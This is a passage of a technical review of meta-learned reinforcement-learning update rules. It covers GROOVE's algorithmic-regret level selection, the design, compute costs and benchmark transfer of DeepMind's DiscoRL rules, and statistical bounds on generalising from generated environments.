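The rules discovered on these five handcrafted levels did better on Min-Atar than rules discovered on 64 random levels. They also beat rules from the same number of random levels on three of the four games. On Asterix, they beat rules from 1,024 random levels. Adding random levels helped least reliably on Asterix, so the kind of level mattered more than the number there.

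Two details complicate this comparison. In the original versions of the handcrafted grid worlds, the objects move to new positions for each new agent, so one design covers many layouts. Jackson and colleagues do not specify whether they kept this feature. If they did, five handcrafted designs contain more variety than five fixed random levels. They also used only the grid worlds from the original set, not the delayed chains, so the suggestion that delayed chains in particular improve transfer to Atari remains untested.

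A theoretical result fits their findings. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives upper limits on how much performance can drop between training and target environments. It finds that adding training tasks may not help unless the number of tasks relevant to the target grows in proportion, but it provides no way to recognise a relevant task in advance. People can design only a limited number of levels by hand, so Jackson and colleagues needed a score that a computer could calculate for any level.

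### From regret to algorithmic regret

The idea comes from unsupervised environment design, a branch of reinforcement learning that automatically selects or generates levels for training an agent. The simplest method is to sample levels at random, but many of them will be trivial or impossible. Another is to look for levels where the agent's return is lowest. This finds difficult levels, but it favours impossible ones most, because the agent always fails on them.

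Regret avoids this problem. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the best return achievable on a level minus the agent's actual return. If the goal is unreachable, the best achievable return equals the agent's, so regret is zero.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced regret for this purpose and proved a guarantee about policies that minimise their worst-case regret over all levels. Suppose success on any level scores between 75 and 100 and failure scores between −1 and 0. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level then has a regret of at most 25 on any level, while a policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least 75 there. So if some policy can succeed on every solvable level, any policy that minimises worst-case regret must also do so.

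Jackson and colleagues apply regret to the update rule instead of to an agent:

$$\text{Regret}(\eta, \phi) = V_\phi(\eta^*_\phi) - V_\phi(\eta)$$

Here φ is a level and η is the rule's parameters. V_φ(η) is the average final return of new agents that start from random parameters and learn level φ with that rule. η*_φ is the value of η that maximizes V_φ(η). Finding it would require a separate discovery process for every level, so nobody can calculate this regret in practice.

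Algorithmic regret replaces the unknown best rule with a hand-designed algorithm 𝒜:

$$\text{Regret}^{\mathcal{A}}(\eta, \phi) = V_\phi(\mathcal{A}) - V_\phi(\eta)$$

Jackson and colleagues used A2C as 𝒜 in their main experiments. The score is high when A2C succeeds on a level and the learned rule does not. A2C's success shows that an ordinary algorithm can learn the level in the time available, so the learned rule has room to improve there.

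### A maze that nobody solves

Grid worlds are small enough for a computer to work out the optimal policy exactly. Jackson and colleagues could therefore also score levels by the gap between the optimal policy's return and that of an agent trained by the learned rule. The two scores can rank levels quite differently, as these invented returns show:

| Level | Optimal policy | A2C | Learned rule | Regret against optimal policy | Algorithmic regret |
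|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long maze | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Distant object | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Nearby object | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Object among hazards | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 |

The maze has a single object at the end of a long route. An optimal policy goes straight to it, but new agents wander at random and never find it in their lifetimes, whether they learn with A2C or the learned rule. The maze therefore ranks as the best level to train on when levels are ranked by regret against the optimal policy. Its algorithmic regret is zero because both kinds of agent fail, so the level with the distant object ranks first by that measure.

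The maze is of little use for discovery because LPG's meta-gradient weights changes to the rule by the return that agents earn. If every agent in the maze earns nothing, the term that contains the return is zero and does not indicate how to change the rule. On the level with the distant object, some agents reach the object, and small changes to the rule can make them reach it more or less often.

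When Jackson and colleagues ran GROOVE with each score, algorithmic regret led to significantly higher returns on all four Min-Atar games than regret against the optimal policy. This surprised them, since the optimal policy contains more information about a level than A2C does. They hypothesize that A2C's imperfection helps because A2C has to learn each level from scratch, as the rule's own agents do. Comparing agents with an optimal policy, which doesn't have to be learned, ignores training time and probably selects artificially difficult levels.

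They did not check whether the selected levels with high optimal-policy regret were unlearnable mazes, so the explanation remains a hypothesis. Results from ordinary agent training make it more plausible. Rutherford and colleagues trained a simulated robot to navigate, scoring levels by its failure rate and using only levels with a reachable goal. On such levels this score closely tracks true regret, and it worked well. When they allowed levels with unreachable goals, the score worked badly because it favoured those levels. The robot kept its skills from level to level, so it could build up to a difficult maze gradually. In rule discovery, each agent starts again from random parameters, so a maze that takes longer than one lifetime to learn is no more useful than an impossible one.

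The table also shows that algorithmic regret, oddly, ranks the easy level with the nearby object above the maze. It ranks the level on which the rule already beats A2C last, although the rule could still improve there.

### Levels with high algorithmic regret

Jackson and colleagues tested this score on fixed sets of levels before using it to select levels during discovery. They discovered one LPG rule in the usual way and ranked 10,000 new levels by its algorithmic regret on each. They then discovered new rules from scratch on only the top-ranked levels, varying the number of levels.

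At every set size, rules discovered on high-regret levels performed better on Min-Atar than rules discovered on random levels. They also performed better on the four games combined than rules discovered on the same number of handcrafted levels, though Jackson and colleagues describe them only as competitive on individual games. As more high-regret levels were added, the resulting rules performed far better than those discovered on the five handcrafted levels.

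The advantage of high-regret levels over random ones shrank as the sets grew. Up to 64 levels, the high-regret sets did better on at least three of the four games, but beyond that each kind of set did better on two. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to dilution. The five highest-regret levels of the 10,000 are the top 0.05%, whereas a set of 1,024 includes the whole top tenth and has a lower average regret. Large random sets are also more likely to include some useful levels by chance, which would narrow the gap further.

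The number and kind of training environments can partly substitute for each other. Selecting environments helps most when the set is small, and a large enough random sample can make up for much of the lack of selection. The ranking in this experiment came from a finished rule and never changed, although the levels that would help a rule most are likely to change as it improves.

### How GROOVE selects levels

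GROOVE updates its choice of levels throughout discovery. It adapts prioritised level replay, an existing method for training single agents, which stores high-scoring levels in a buffer and returns to them. The loop works as follows:

1. **Sampling.** When a new lifetime begins, GROOVE chooses with equal probability between generating a random level and replaying one from the buffer. The buffer holds up to 4,000 levels.
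2. **Training.** A new agent learns the level with the current rule. After every five agent updates, GROOVE uses meta-gradients from 512 lifetimes running in parallel to improve the rule, as LPG does.
3. **Scoring.** At the end of the lifetime, GROOVE calculates the level's algorithmic regret from the final returns of this agent and of a second agent trained on the same level with A2C.
4. **Storing.** It updates the buffer with the level and its score. High-scoring levels are more likely to come up for replay, and prioritised level replay also takes into account how long ago it last used each level.

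Suppose the level with the distant object enters the buffer with a score of 0.5. As discovery keeps replaying it, the rule gradually improves on similar levels. At the next replay, A2C's agent again gets a return of 0.7, but the rule's agent now gets 0.65. The level's score falls to 0.05, and levels on which the rule still lags replace it.

When training a single agent, a few episodes with its current policy are enough to score a level, but GROOVE has to train two agents for a whole lifetime to obtain one score. Jackson and colleagues therefore decided against training a second neural network to generate high-regret levels, which would have needed far more scores. Such generators had also done worse than replay methods in earlier work on single agents.

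### Does the reference have to be A2C?

A2C was the best of the four references that Jackson and colleagues tried. Using PPO as the reference gave lower returns than using A2C on all four Min-Atar games, but both were better references than a random agent or an optimal expert. The expert has the weakness that the maze illustrates. The random agent's weakness is that its return is low almost everywhere, so the score is highest where the rule's agents do no better than chance, including on impossible levels.

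They give two possible reasons for PPO's lower results. The first is that PPO learned the grid worlds less well than A2C did, especially the difficult handcrafted ones, so it was less useful for identifying which difficult levels an algorithm can learn. The second is that PPO uses clipping, which LPG's form cannot represent. If PPO solves a level because of clipping, that level may have high algorithmic regret no matter how long discovery continues.

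Regret that training cannot reduce is a known problem in environment design. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes how chance or hidden information in a level can keep regret permanently high, so that regret no longer indicates how much an agent can learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) proposes working in rounds, each using levels that earlier rounds have not sampled. GROOVE does not do this, but choosing a reference that LPG can imitate removes one source of the problem.

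Jackson and colleagues also tried two scores that need no reference algorithm. Both measure how far the returns differ from a value function's estimates, and both had worked well for training single agents. In this study, the scores beat random selection significantly on only one of the four games. When Rutherford and colleagues later trained their robot, they found that scores of this type were related more to how often the robot already succeeded than to how much it could still learn, so much of its training went into levels it had mastered.

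Their alternative, learnability, is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on a level. It is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds nine times out of ten, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. In rule discovery, p could be the share of new agents that the rule trains successfully. This would make A2C unnecessary, but estimating p would take several lifetimes per level. Learnability would also be zero on levels where the rule always fails and A2C succeeds, which algorithmic regret ranks highest.

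DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent to master new tasks within a few episodes. According to Hoppmann and Scholz, DeepMind kept a training task only if a simple control policy did badly on it and the agent did neither too well nor too badly. The comparison with the control policy excluded tasks that need no skill, whereas GROOVE uses A2C to exclude tasks that are too hard to learn. The Adaptive Agent generalised better with this selection than with uniform sampling, so choosing training tasks by comparison can also help systems other than update rules.

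### GROOVE on Atari and Procgen

On new grid worlds from the training generator, GROOVE's rules had a higher average return than LPG's. The gain came from the harder levels. LPG's rules failed to reach 75% of A2C's return on nearly three times as many levels as GROOVE's did. The two sets of rules did about equally well on the levels where they scored best.

The larger test compared GROOVE and LPG on 57 Atari games, after both had been discovered only on grid worlds. Jackson and colleagues report that GROOVE had the higher average score on 39 games and LPG on 17, with a tie on Montezuma's Revenge. GROOVE also had a significantly higher interquartile mean (IQM).

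If neither method were better and the games were independent, a split as uneven as 39 to 17 would occur about once in 200 comparisons. However, the games are not fully independent. Each method had five discovered rules, and each rule trained one agent on each game, so one unusually good or bad rule could affect the results on many games. The difference was statistically significant on only 12 of the 57 individual games. The result is convincing evidence that GROOVE does better on average, but it gives little information about which games benefit.

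Tuning is unlikely to explain GROOVE's advantage over LPG. Jackson and colleagues used LPG to tune the settings that the two methods share, then used the same values for GROOVE. Only the level-buffer settings were specific to GROOVE, and they chose those on grid worlds.

The LPG in this comparison has the same architecture as the one Oh and colleagues published, but it was trained on random levels from the new generator, without delayed chains or the hyperparameter bandit. The comparison isolates the effect of selecting levels, as intended, but it does not show that GROOVE would beat a rule discovered on the original 15 environments.

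Both methods performed far worse than hand-designed algorithms. Their IQMs were only about a tenth of the human level, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the best hand-designed algorithms do better. Choosing better grid worlds improved transfer to Atari, but not nearly enough to make the rule preferable in practice.

GROOVE did better than LPG on two of the four Procgen games and worse on one, with no difference on the fourth. Four games are too few to settle whether GROOVE's advantage extends to Procgen. Jackson and colleagues also chose only games that A2C could learn, which ruled out most of Procgen.

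### How far the findings extend

Jackson and colleagues trained only on grid worlds from one generator, with lookup-table agents. They chose grid worlds because they run fast, and caution that their conclusions may not hold for more complex environments. In their experiments, "number" means how many levels from this generator were used, and "kind" means which ones. We therefore can't tell from these experiments whether adding a thousand grid worlds would help transfer more or less than adding one game with images.

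Even within one family, levels can vary in several ways at once. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies environments and reward functions separately, using an agent that adapts through its memory instead of an update rule. Adding more of either helped the agent generalise, but only a diverse mixture of both closed the gap between training and test tasks. Jackson and colleagues' generator changes layouts and rewards together, so the benefit of adding levels could come mainly from either one.

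The experiments also used only one rule architecture, LPG, and some of what makes a level useful may be specific to it. For example, a level may be useful because it exercises LPG's prediction vector. A rule with a different form might need other levels, or might gain less from selection because more of its behaviour is built in. Goldie and colleagues later discovered several other kinds of learned algorithm on random grid worlds and tested them on ten environments outside that family. They used one random distribution of levels, so they did not test whether selection would help those algorithms as it helped LPG.

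The dependence on A2C is harder to remove. Algorithmic regret finds levels where the rule is worse than A2C, and so directs discovery towards problems that A2C can already solve. Once the rule matches A2C on every level, all the scores are close to zero and their ranking is mostly noise. The rule can still overtake A2C, because the outer loop maximises the agents' return rather than their similarity to A2C's agents, but the choice of levels no longer helps. Problems that A2C cannot solve, such as the long maze, never get priority, although a new algorithm would be most valuable there. Gaspard's randomly generated games also depend on an existing algorithm, since Gaspard kept only those on which a variant of DQN could outperform simple patterns of action.

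A possible remedy is to replace the reference during discovery, for instance with the best rule found so far or with whichever of several algorithms does best on each level. Either would allow a stronger reference than A2C. The comparison with PPO suggests a limit, because using a stronger reference may only turn up levels that the rule's architecture cannot learn to solve.

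## What changed when rules were discovered on full-scale games?

Even when GROOVE's rules were discovered on well-chosen grid worlds, agents trained with them reached only about a tenth of human level on Atari. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) replaced toy environments with full-scale games. They discovered one rule, Disco57, on the 57 Atari games, and another, Disco103, on those games plus two more suites. Agents trained with these rules beat the best existing algorithms on some benchmarks and were competitive on others, including benchmarks not used in discovery.

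DiscoRL, the name for the method and its rules, differs from LPG in more than its training environments. Its agents predict far more, it has a memory that lasts for an agent's whole lifetime, its value function is designed by hand, and it used more than 150 times as much computation. Each of these differences could explain part of the improvement.

### What the agent predicts

An LPG agent has two outputs, a policy and one prediction vector. A DiscoRL agent has five. A reader's notes on the DeepMind paper, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, describe their roles, and asystemoffields, in *disco-torch*, a community version of Disco103 for the PyTorch programming library, gives their sizes. For a game with 18 actions they are:

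| Output | Symbol | Size | Where its target comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | π(s) | 18 | The discovered rule |
| Prediction for the state | y(s) | 600 | The discovered rule |
| Prediction for each action | z(s, a) | 18 × 600 | The discovered rule |
| Value of each action | q(s, a) | 18 × 601 | A hand-designed formula |
| Next step's policy, for each action | p(s, a) | 18 × 18 | A hand-designed formula |

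That makes 22,560 numbers for every state, where an LPG agent in the same game outputs 48.

The vector y describes the state regardless of what the agent does next, while z describes each possible action separately. An agent in Space Invaders that can fire or move left outputs one y for the current screen, one z for firing and another z for moving left. Neither y nor z has a preset meaning. LPG's predictions covered only states, so its rule could evaluate an action only by what happened after the agent took it.

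### From experience to targets

At each update the rule receives short sequences of play, 29 steps long in the *disco-torch* example. It processes them as follows, according to asystemoffields:

1. One small network reduces the 600 numbers of y to a single number, and another does the same for z. A third reduces nine numbers about each action to two.
2. An LSTM with 256 units goes through the sequence from the last step to the first. It takes in 27 numbers per step, where LPG's took in six.
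3. A slower network multiplies each of the LSTM's 256 outputs by a factor that depends on the agent's earlier updates.
4. The rule turns the results into a 600-number target for y, another for z, and one number per action, which together define a target policy.

The rule has about 754,000 parameters in total. Its core keeps much of LPG's design, including the backward pass and the reduction of each prediction vector to one number. Lengthening the vector from 30 numbers to 600 therefore lets the agent represent more, but the rule still receives only one number per vector.

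The agent then adjusts its parameters θ to reduce a loss, which the reading notes give in simplified form as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} + \sum_{x \in \{\pi,\,y,\,z\}} D(\hat{x}, x_\theta)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the policy and the two kinds of prediction. D is a Kullback–Leibler-type distance, the hats mark the rule's targets, and 𝓛_aux covers the two outputs with hand-designed targets.

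In DiscoRL, π̂ is a whole policy, whereas in LPG it was a single number for how strongly to favour or avoid the action the agent took. DiscoRL can therefore also control how the update affects the actions not taken. Suppose an agent gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, takes the first, and does badly. With π̂ = −1, LPG pushes the scores behind those probabilities by −0.5, +0.3 and +0.2. The other two actions gain in proportion to their existing probabilities, and the rule cannot change that split. If DiscoRL's target is 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the pushes are −0.3, +0.4 and −0.1, which raise the second action's score and lower the other two.

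The same small network produces the target for every action, so the rule can serve a game with three actions or one with 18.

According to the reading notes, the paper argues that producing targets also allows updates that a rule with a single loss value could not express. For example, bootstrapping should change the current state's estimate but not the next state's. Ordinary differentiation of a loss that measured the gap between the two would change both. A rule that outputs targets can treat the next state's prediction as fixed, as LPG's could.

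### A memory that lasts the whole lifetime

LPG keeps no memory between updates, so the same batch of experience and the same predictions produce the same targets whether the agent has just started training or has almost finished. DiscoRL adds a second recurrent network, the slower one in step 3, whose 128-unit state carries over between updates. After each update, this network takes in averages over the batch, and its new state affects the next update, so the rule can train an agent differently early and late in training.

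A run that asystemoffields published seems to show this in Catch, a game in which the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling ball. The agent caught 12% of the balls after 50 updates, 18% after 250, 95% after 350, and all of them from 400 onwards. According to the run's notes, the start was slow because the memory was warming up. That may be right, but agents often improve suddenly for other reasons, such as having gathered enough good experience to learn from.

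Luo tested the memory by interfering with it while agents learned a larger version of Catch. On a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect, agents scored 0.974 with the memory working normally, 0.951 when Luo froze its contents after 400 updates, and 0.790 when Luo reset it to zero after every update. In this game, agents learned most of the task without the memory, and most of the memory's benefit came from what it had stored early in the lifetime.

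### The parts that people designed

In LPG, meta-learning had to discover something that worked like a value function. DiscoRL agents start with a value function, q, which has a conventional target. The code that asystemoffields ported includes Retrace for computing this target. Retrace is a standard method for estimating returns from experience collected by an earlier version of the policy. The remaining output, p, predicts the agent's policy one step later.

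Full-scale games also differ far more in their scoring than LPG's toy environments did. According to Luo, the value head deals with this by first compressing a value x:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\big(\sqrt{|x|+1} - 1\big) + 0.001\,x$$

Compression turns a value of 1 into 0.415 and a value of 1,000 into 31.64, so a thousandfold difference shrinks to about 76-fold. The agent represents the compressed number by outputting probabilities for 601 categories, one for each whole number from −300 to 300. The target for 31.64 puts 36% of the probability on 31 and 64% on 32, which gives a weighted average of 31.64. Values up to about 58,700 fit within this range.

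This encoding handles some of the differences between scoring systems, so the discovered rule doesn't have to. Luo compared it with two simpler versions on Catch, and the scores were 0.997, 0.999 and 1.000. But rewards in Catch are small, so they needed little compression, and the test doesn't show how much compression matters on Atari.

DiscoRL agents also learn from a replay buffer. In the *disco-torch* example, each stretch of play is used in about 32 updates, whereas LPG used each batch once. Reusing experience usually helps an agent learn from fewer steps, whether its update rule was discovered by machine or designed by hand, so some of DiscoRL's advantage over LPG probably comes from this reuse.

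### What the discovered predictions contain

There was less need for y and z to become a value function, as LPG's predictions had, because one was already supplied. Oh and colleagues found that y and z carry information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and changes in the policy's entropy (how undecided the agent is between actions). According to the reading notes, the predictions often spike just before a large reward. They also depend on different parts of the screen than the policy and value function do.

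Changing the predictions for later states also strongly changed the targets for the current state. So the rule, like LPG, had learned to bootstrap from predictions whose meaning nobody had chosen. Luo points out that this analysis covered Disco57, so Disco103 may use its predictions differently.

These findings give some reason to expect transfer, because large rewards and changes in how certain an agent is about what to do occur in almost any game. A rule that depended on, say, the rhythm of Atari's scoring would be less likely to work well elsewhere. But the analysis doesn't establish that the predictions cause the transfer.

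### What discovery cost

DiscoRL improves its rule by meta-gradients, as LPG does. The reading notes write the calculation as

$$\nabla_\eta J(\eta) \approx \mathbb{E}\big[\,(\nabla_\eta\,\theta)\,(\nabla_\theta\,J(\theta))\,\big]$$

The first factor is how the agent's parameters θ would change if the rule η changed slightly. The second is how the agent's performance depends on those parameters. Their product is the effect of the rule on performance.

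The first factor takes the most computing resources. An agent's update is already a derivative, so finding out how it depends on the rule means differentiating a derivative, over several successive updates. This takes little computation for a lookup table, but for hundreds of large networks playing from images, the intermediate results can fill the machines' memory.

*Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the methods that made this feasible. Software usually computes derivatives backward from the result, so it must store intermediate values until it reaches them. Forward differentiation instead computes derivatives alongside the original calculation. Combining the two reduced memory use more than tenfold and running time by up to 25% in modern meta-learning setups. Oh and colleagues also made every agent, environment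 and meta-training step deterministic so they could resume an interrupted run or repeat one exactly.

Discovery remained expensive all the same. Luo gives the hardware and hours for Disco103, and the reading notes the other DiscoRL figures in this table:

| | LPG | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 15 | 57 | 103 |
| Agents learning at once | 960 | 128 | 206 |
| TPU cores | 16 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
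| Hours | about 24 | 64 | 60 |
| Core-hours | about 384 | 65,536 | 122,880 |
| Core-hours per environment | about 26 | 1,150 | 1,193 |

Discovering Disco103 would have taken 14 years on a single core. The comparison with LPG is approximate because the cores may be from different generations.

Discovering Disco57 took about 170 times as many core-hours as discovering LPG, but only a little over three times as many steps. Disco57 reached its best version after about 600 million steps per game, which Gaspard calculates as 34.2 billion steps over the 57 games, while LPG's discovery took about ten billion. Core-hours grew more than steps mainly because each step takes far more computation when the agent is a large network processing screen images.

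Six hundred million steps per game is also only about three complete Atari experiments, roughly what a researcher uses to test one new idea with three runs on each of the 57 games. Agents in discovery had lifetimes of 20, 50, 100 or 200 million steps, so each game's total was equivalent to three of the longest lifetimes or thirty of the shortest. Part of the reason so few lifetimes were enough must be that the meta-gradient can improve the rule many times within one lifetime, whereas a method that scores whole lifetimes gets one result from each.

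### Which results are evidence of transfer?

Oh and colleagues used six benchmarks, and whether a benchmark was new depends on which rule is being tested. The table combines their description of the discovery sets with the results in the reading notes.

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, 57 games | **Used for discovery.** IQM of 13.86, above earlier hand-designed rules | **Used for discovery.** About the same as Disco57 |
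| ProcGen, 16 games with generated levels | Unseen. Better than published methods | **Used for discovery.** Better than Disco57 |
| DMLab-30, 30 three-dimensional tasks | Unseen. Below Disco103 | **Used for discovery.** Better than Disco57 |
| Crafter, a survival game | Unseen. Competitive | Unseen. Human level |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Unseen. Third on the 2021 challenge leaderboard | Unseen. Better than Disco57 |
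| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Unseen. Below Disco103 | Unseen. Close to the best result, MuZero's |

Disco57's IQM of 13.86 on Atari means that the middle half of its results averaged almost 14 times human level. Its lead over GROOVE's rules doesn't show that it transfers better, because Disco57 was discovered on those same games, while GROOVE's rules were discovered without any Atari games.

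ProcGen is the best benchmark for judging Disco57, because the rule beat published methods on its 16 unseen games. It is also the smallest change of domain among the five unseen benchmarks. Its games are two-dimensional, the agent plays from the screen, and many of the games resemble Atari games. DMLab-30 is further from Atari, since its agents see a three-dimensional world in the first person.

NetHack, a long and intricate game in which the player explores a dungeon and can easily die for good, is even less like Atari. Disco57's agent would have placed third on the NeurIPS 2021 competition leaderboard, without the special rewards or hand-made subtasks that can make the game easier to learn. This is strong evidence that a rule discovered on Atari can train a good agent in a very different game. The placing is a rough measure, though, because it depends on who entered and how much computing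 they used. It also leaves open how the same agent would have done with a hand-designed rule.

The same difficulty affects most comparisons with published methods. Those methods use different networks and training budgets, so beating them shows that the whole DiscoRL system is good. Isolating the rule's contribution would require training otherwise identical agents with DiscoRL and with, say, PPO, and giving both the same tuning.

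In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a puzzle impossible, and looking ahead helps. MuZero, a DeepMind algorithm, looks ahead using a learned model of the game. Disco103 came close to MuZero's result, although few of the games in its discovery set make a single careless move so damaging. That difference makes Sokoban a good test of whether a rule can handle a new kind of problem as well as new graphics and controls.

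All six benchmarks are games with a fixed list of actions, so they don't test continuous control, where the agent sets quantities such as the force on a robot's joint. The rule's form is also an obstacle there, because it produces one target number per action and a force can take infinitely many values.

### Larger agents, longer lifetimes and other people's computers

Oh and colleagues report good results with larger agents and more data than they used for discovery. These results matter for compute as well as for transfer. Meta-gradients take a lot of compute for large agents, so it helps if researchers can discover a rule with small agents and then use it on large ones.

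According to Gaspard, the published Atari evaluation ran for 200 million steps per agent, which was also the longest lifetime used in discovery. The Atari score is therefore not evidence of how the rule performs in longer training.

Outside researchers can check some of these results. Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025), the project's public code, contains the trained weights of Disco103 and programs for using the rule and discovering new ones. It includes only two environments, both versions of Catch, and DeepMind does not plan to maintain it. Disco103 was trained on Atari, ProcGen and DMLab-30, so outsiders need other environments to test whether it transfers. With Disco57, they could have repeated the transfer from Atari to ProcGen and DMLab-30.

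People outside DeepMind have mostly worked with much smaller agents and shorter lifetimes, and their results are more mixed. For example, Disco103 beat DQN on only two of Gaspard's six small tasks.

Luo had more trouble with Pong, a game from the discovery set. In 30 runs on the full Atari version, every agent stayed close to the lowest possible score. After a million steps, the first layer of the network did not respond to any of 18 test screens. Such an agent cannot tell one screen from another, so no update rule could teach it to play. Luo treats this as a fault in the setup that should be fixed before anyone draws conclusions about the rule. A million steps is also only a twentieth of the shortest lifetime in discovery. Still, Disco103 had trained Pong agents successfully at DeepMind, so using a game in discovery does not guarantee that the rule will work on it with a different network,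 learning rate and lifetime.

### Do more varied environments give a better rule?

Oh and colleagues conclude that the discovered rule gets better with the number, diversity and complexity of the training environments, and with the total amount of experience. If that is right, the way to improve transfer is to add more and harder games.

The comparison of Disco57 with Disco103 supports part of this. Disco103 did better on every benchmark except Atari, where the two were about level. Its gains on ProcGen and DMLab-30 are unsurprising because it had trained on them, but its gains on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban are relevant because those benchmarks were new to both rules.

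The improvement could come from any of several changes, however. Disco103 had 46 more environments, all from suites that Disco57 had not used, as well as 78 more agents and nearly twice the core-hours.

More computing is the least convincing explanation. Computing per environment barely rose, from 1,150 core-hours to 1,193, and the number of agents per environment fell slightly, from 2.2 to 2.0. If a larger total budget made for a better rule overall, one would also expect Disco103 to score higher on Atari, but it did not. This isn't conclusive, because Atari scores may have been close to the most that this form of rule can achieve, or the extra computing may only have offset the difficulty of serving 46 other environments with the same rule.

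That leaves the environments themselves, but their number and variety increased together, as with LPG's three training sets, so we can't tell whether 46 more Atari-style games would have helped as much. Discovering a rule on 57 environments drawn from all three suites, with Disco57's budget, would settle this. If that rule did as well as Disco103 on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, variety would be the explanation. If it did no better than Disco57, number would look more important. The grid-world experiments with GROOVE make it likely that both matter, but those levels all came from one generator, and moving from Atari to a three-dimensional world is a much larger change.

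The effect of environment complexity is even harder to isolate. DiscoRL beats LPG by a wide margin, and according to the reading notes, the paper suggests that toy environments are not enough to discover rules for hard problems. But LPG also had a simpler form, smaller predictions, no lifetime memory and a fraction of the compute, so its lower scores cannot be attributed to grid worlds alone. A fairer comparison would keep DiscoRL's procedure and change only the environments. Gaspard did something close to this with simple generated games, and the resulting rule lost to DQN on nearly every test. DiscoRL's form is therefore not enough to produce a strong rule. However, Gaspard's discovery run used less than a hundredth of Disco57's experience, which may matter as much as the simplicity of the games.

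Luck may also explain part of the difference, since the comparison is between only two rules, Disco57 and Disco103. At 65,000 core-hours or more per rule, even a few repeats would be a major undertaking. Agreement across three unseen benchmarks is only limited evidence against luck, since a rule that was good by chance would tend to do well on all three.

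## Would an unlimited supply of generated environments be enough?

People designed the games and tasks used to discover Disco103, and the supply of suitable ones is limited. A generator can produce new environments indefinitely with little extra work. Gaspard tried an extreme version of this in 2026, using random neural networks as the games. According to statistical theory, a rule that does well on a large enough sample of environments from a generator will almost certainly do well on others from the same generator, but this guarantee does not extend to environments of another kind.

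### What more samples guarantee

Suppose 1,000 candidate rules each train a successful agent in half of all environments. If someone tries them all on sixteen environments, about two will succeed in at least fourteen by luck alone. Discovery keeps the rule that scored best, so that rule's training score tends to be higher than its success rate across all environments.

Kandasamy, in *Statistical Learning Theory*, derives a limit on this kind of error. To apply it to update rules, assume that discovery chooses among M rules, that the n training environments are independent draws from one distribution, and that returns lie between 0 and 1. Take a single rule, fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that its average return on the n environments differs from its expected return by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that this happens to at least one of M rules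 is at most M times as large. Setting that probability equal to δ and solving for ε gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule's training average is within ε of its expected return, including the rule that discovery selects. For M = 1,000 candidate rules and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.58 with 16 environments, 0.23 with 103 and 0.07 with 1,000. Returns range from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees very little with 16 environments, but with 1,000 the training average is a fairly accurate estimate of expected return. The number of candidate rules matters much less, since increasing it to a million would raise ε with 1,000 environments only to 0.09.

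A finite M is a simplification, because real rules have continuous parameters, which allow infinitely many rules. Kandasamy handles such cases by covering the space of candidates with a finite grid, fine enough that every candidate lies close to a grid point. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so its logarithm grows roughly linearly. If each of Disco103's roughly 754,000 parameters is a 32-bit number, ln M is about 16.7 million, and ε stays above 1 until n passes eight million. Discovery evidently works with far fewer environments than that, and Kandasamy notes that complex models may do much better in practice than such limits suggest.

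Generated environments at least satisfy the assumption of independent draws. The 57 Atari games aren't a random sample from any known distribution.

Greater variety also means that more environments are needed to cover the range. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks*, studied how many tasks an agent must train on before it adapts almost optimally to new ones from the same distribution. Their method estimates the task distribution from the training tasks and then trains on fresh samples from the estimate, which turns a finite set into an unlimited supply. Their upper bound on how far the agent falls short of optimal shrinks roughly as n^(−1/(2+d)) in the most favourable case, where n is the number of training tasks and d is the number of quantities that describe a task. If tasks differ only in where the goal lies along a semicircle, d is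 1, and halving the bound takes about eight times as many tasks; if d is 10, it takes about 4,000 times as many. This work concerns fast adaptation, not update rules, but a generator whose environments can differ in many ways faces a similar difficulty.

### When the test environments come from another family

A change of family adds a term to the limit. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the standard result for classifiers, and Tian (2024) gives it in terms of total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. Applied to update rules, the same reasoning gives

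$$J_Q(\eta) \;\ge\; \hat{J}_P(\eta) - \varepsilon - d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P, Q)$$

Here Ĵ_P(η) is the average return of rule η on training environments drawn from P, and J_Q(η) is its expected return on environments from the target distribution Q. The distance d_TV is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

Suppose a rule's average return is 0.8 on 1,000 training environments, a sample size for which ε is 0.07. If nine in ten of those environments came from the target distribution, the distance would be at most 0.1, and the rule's expected return on the target would be at least 0.63. For a rule trained on grid worlds and tested on Atari, the distance is 1 because no Atari game is a grid world. The rule's expected return on Atari is then at least −0.27, which is true of any rule because returns cannot be negative. Generating more grid worlds reduces ε but leaves the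 distance at 1, so it cannot by itself guarantee transfer to Atari.

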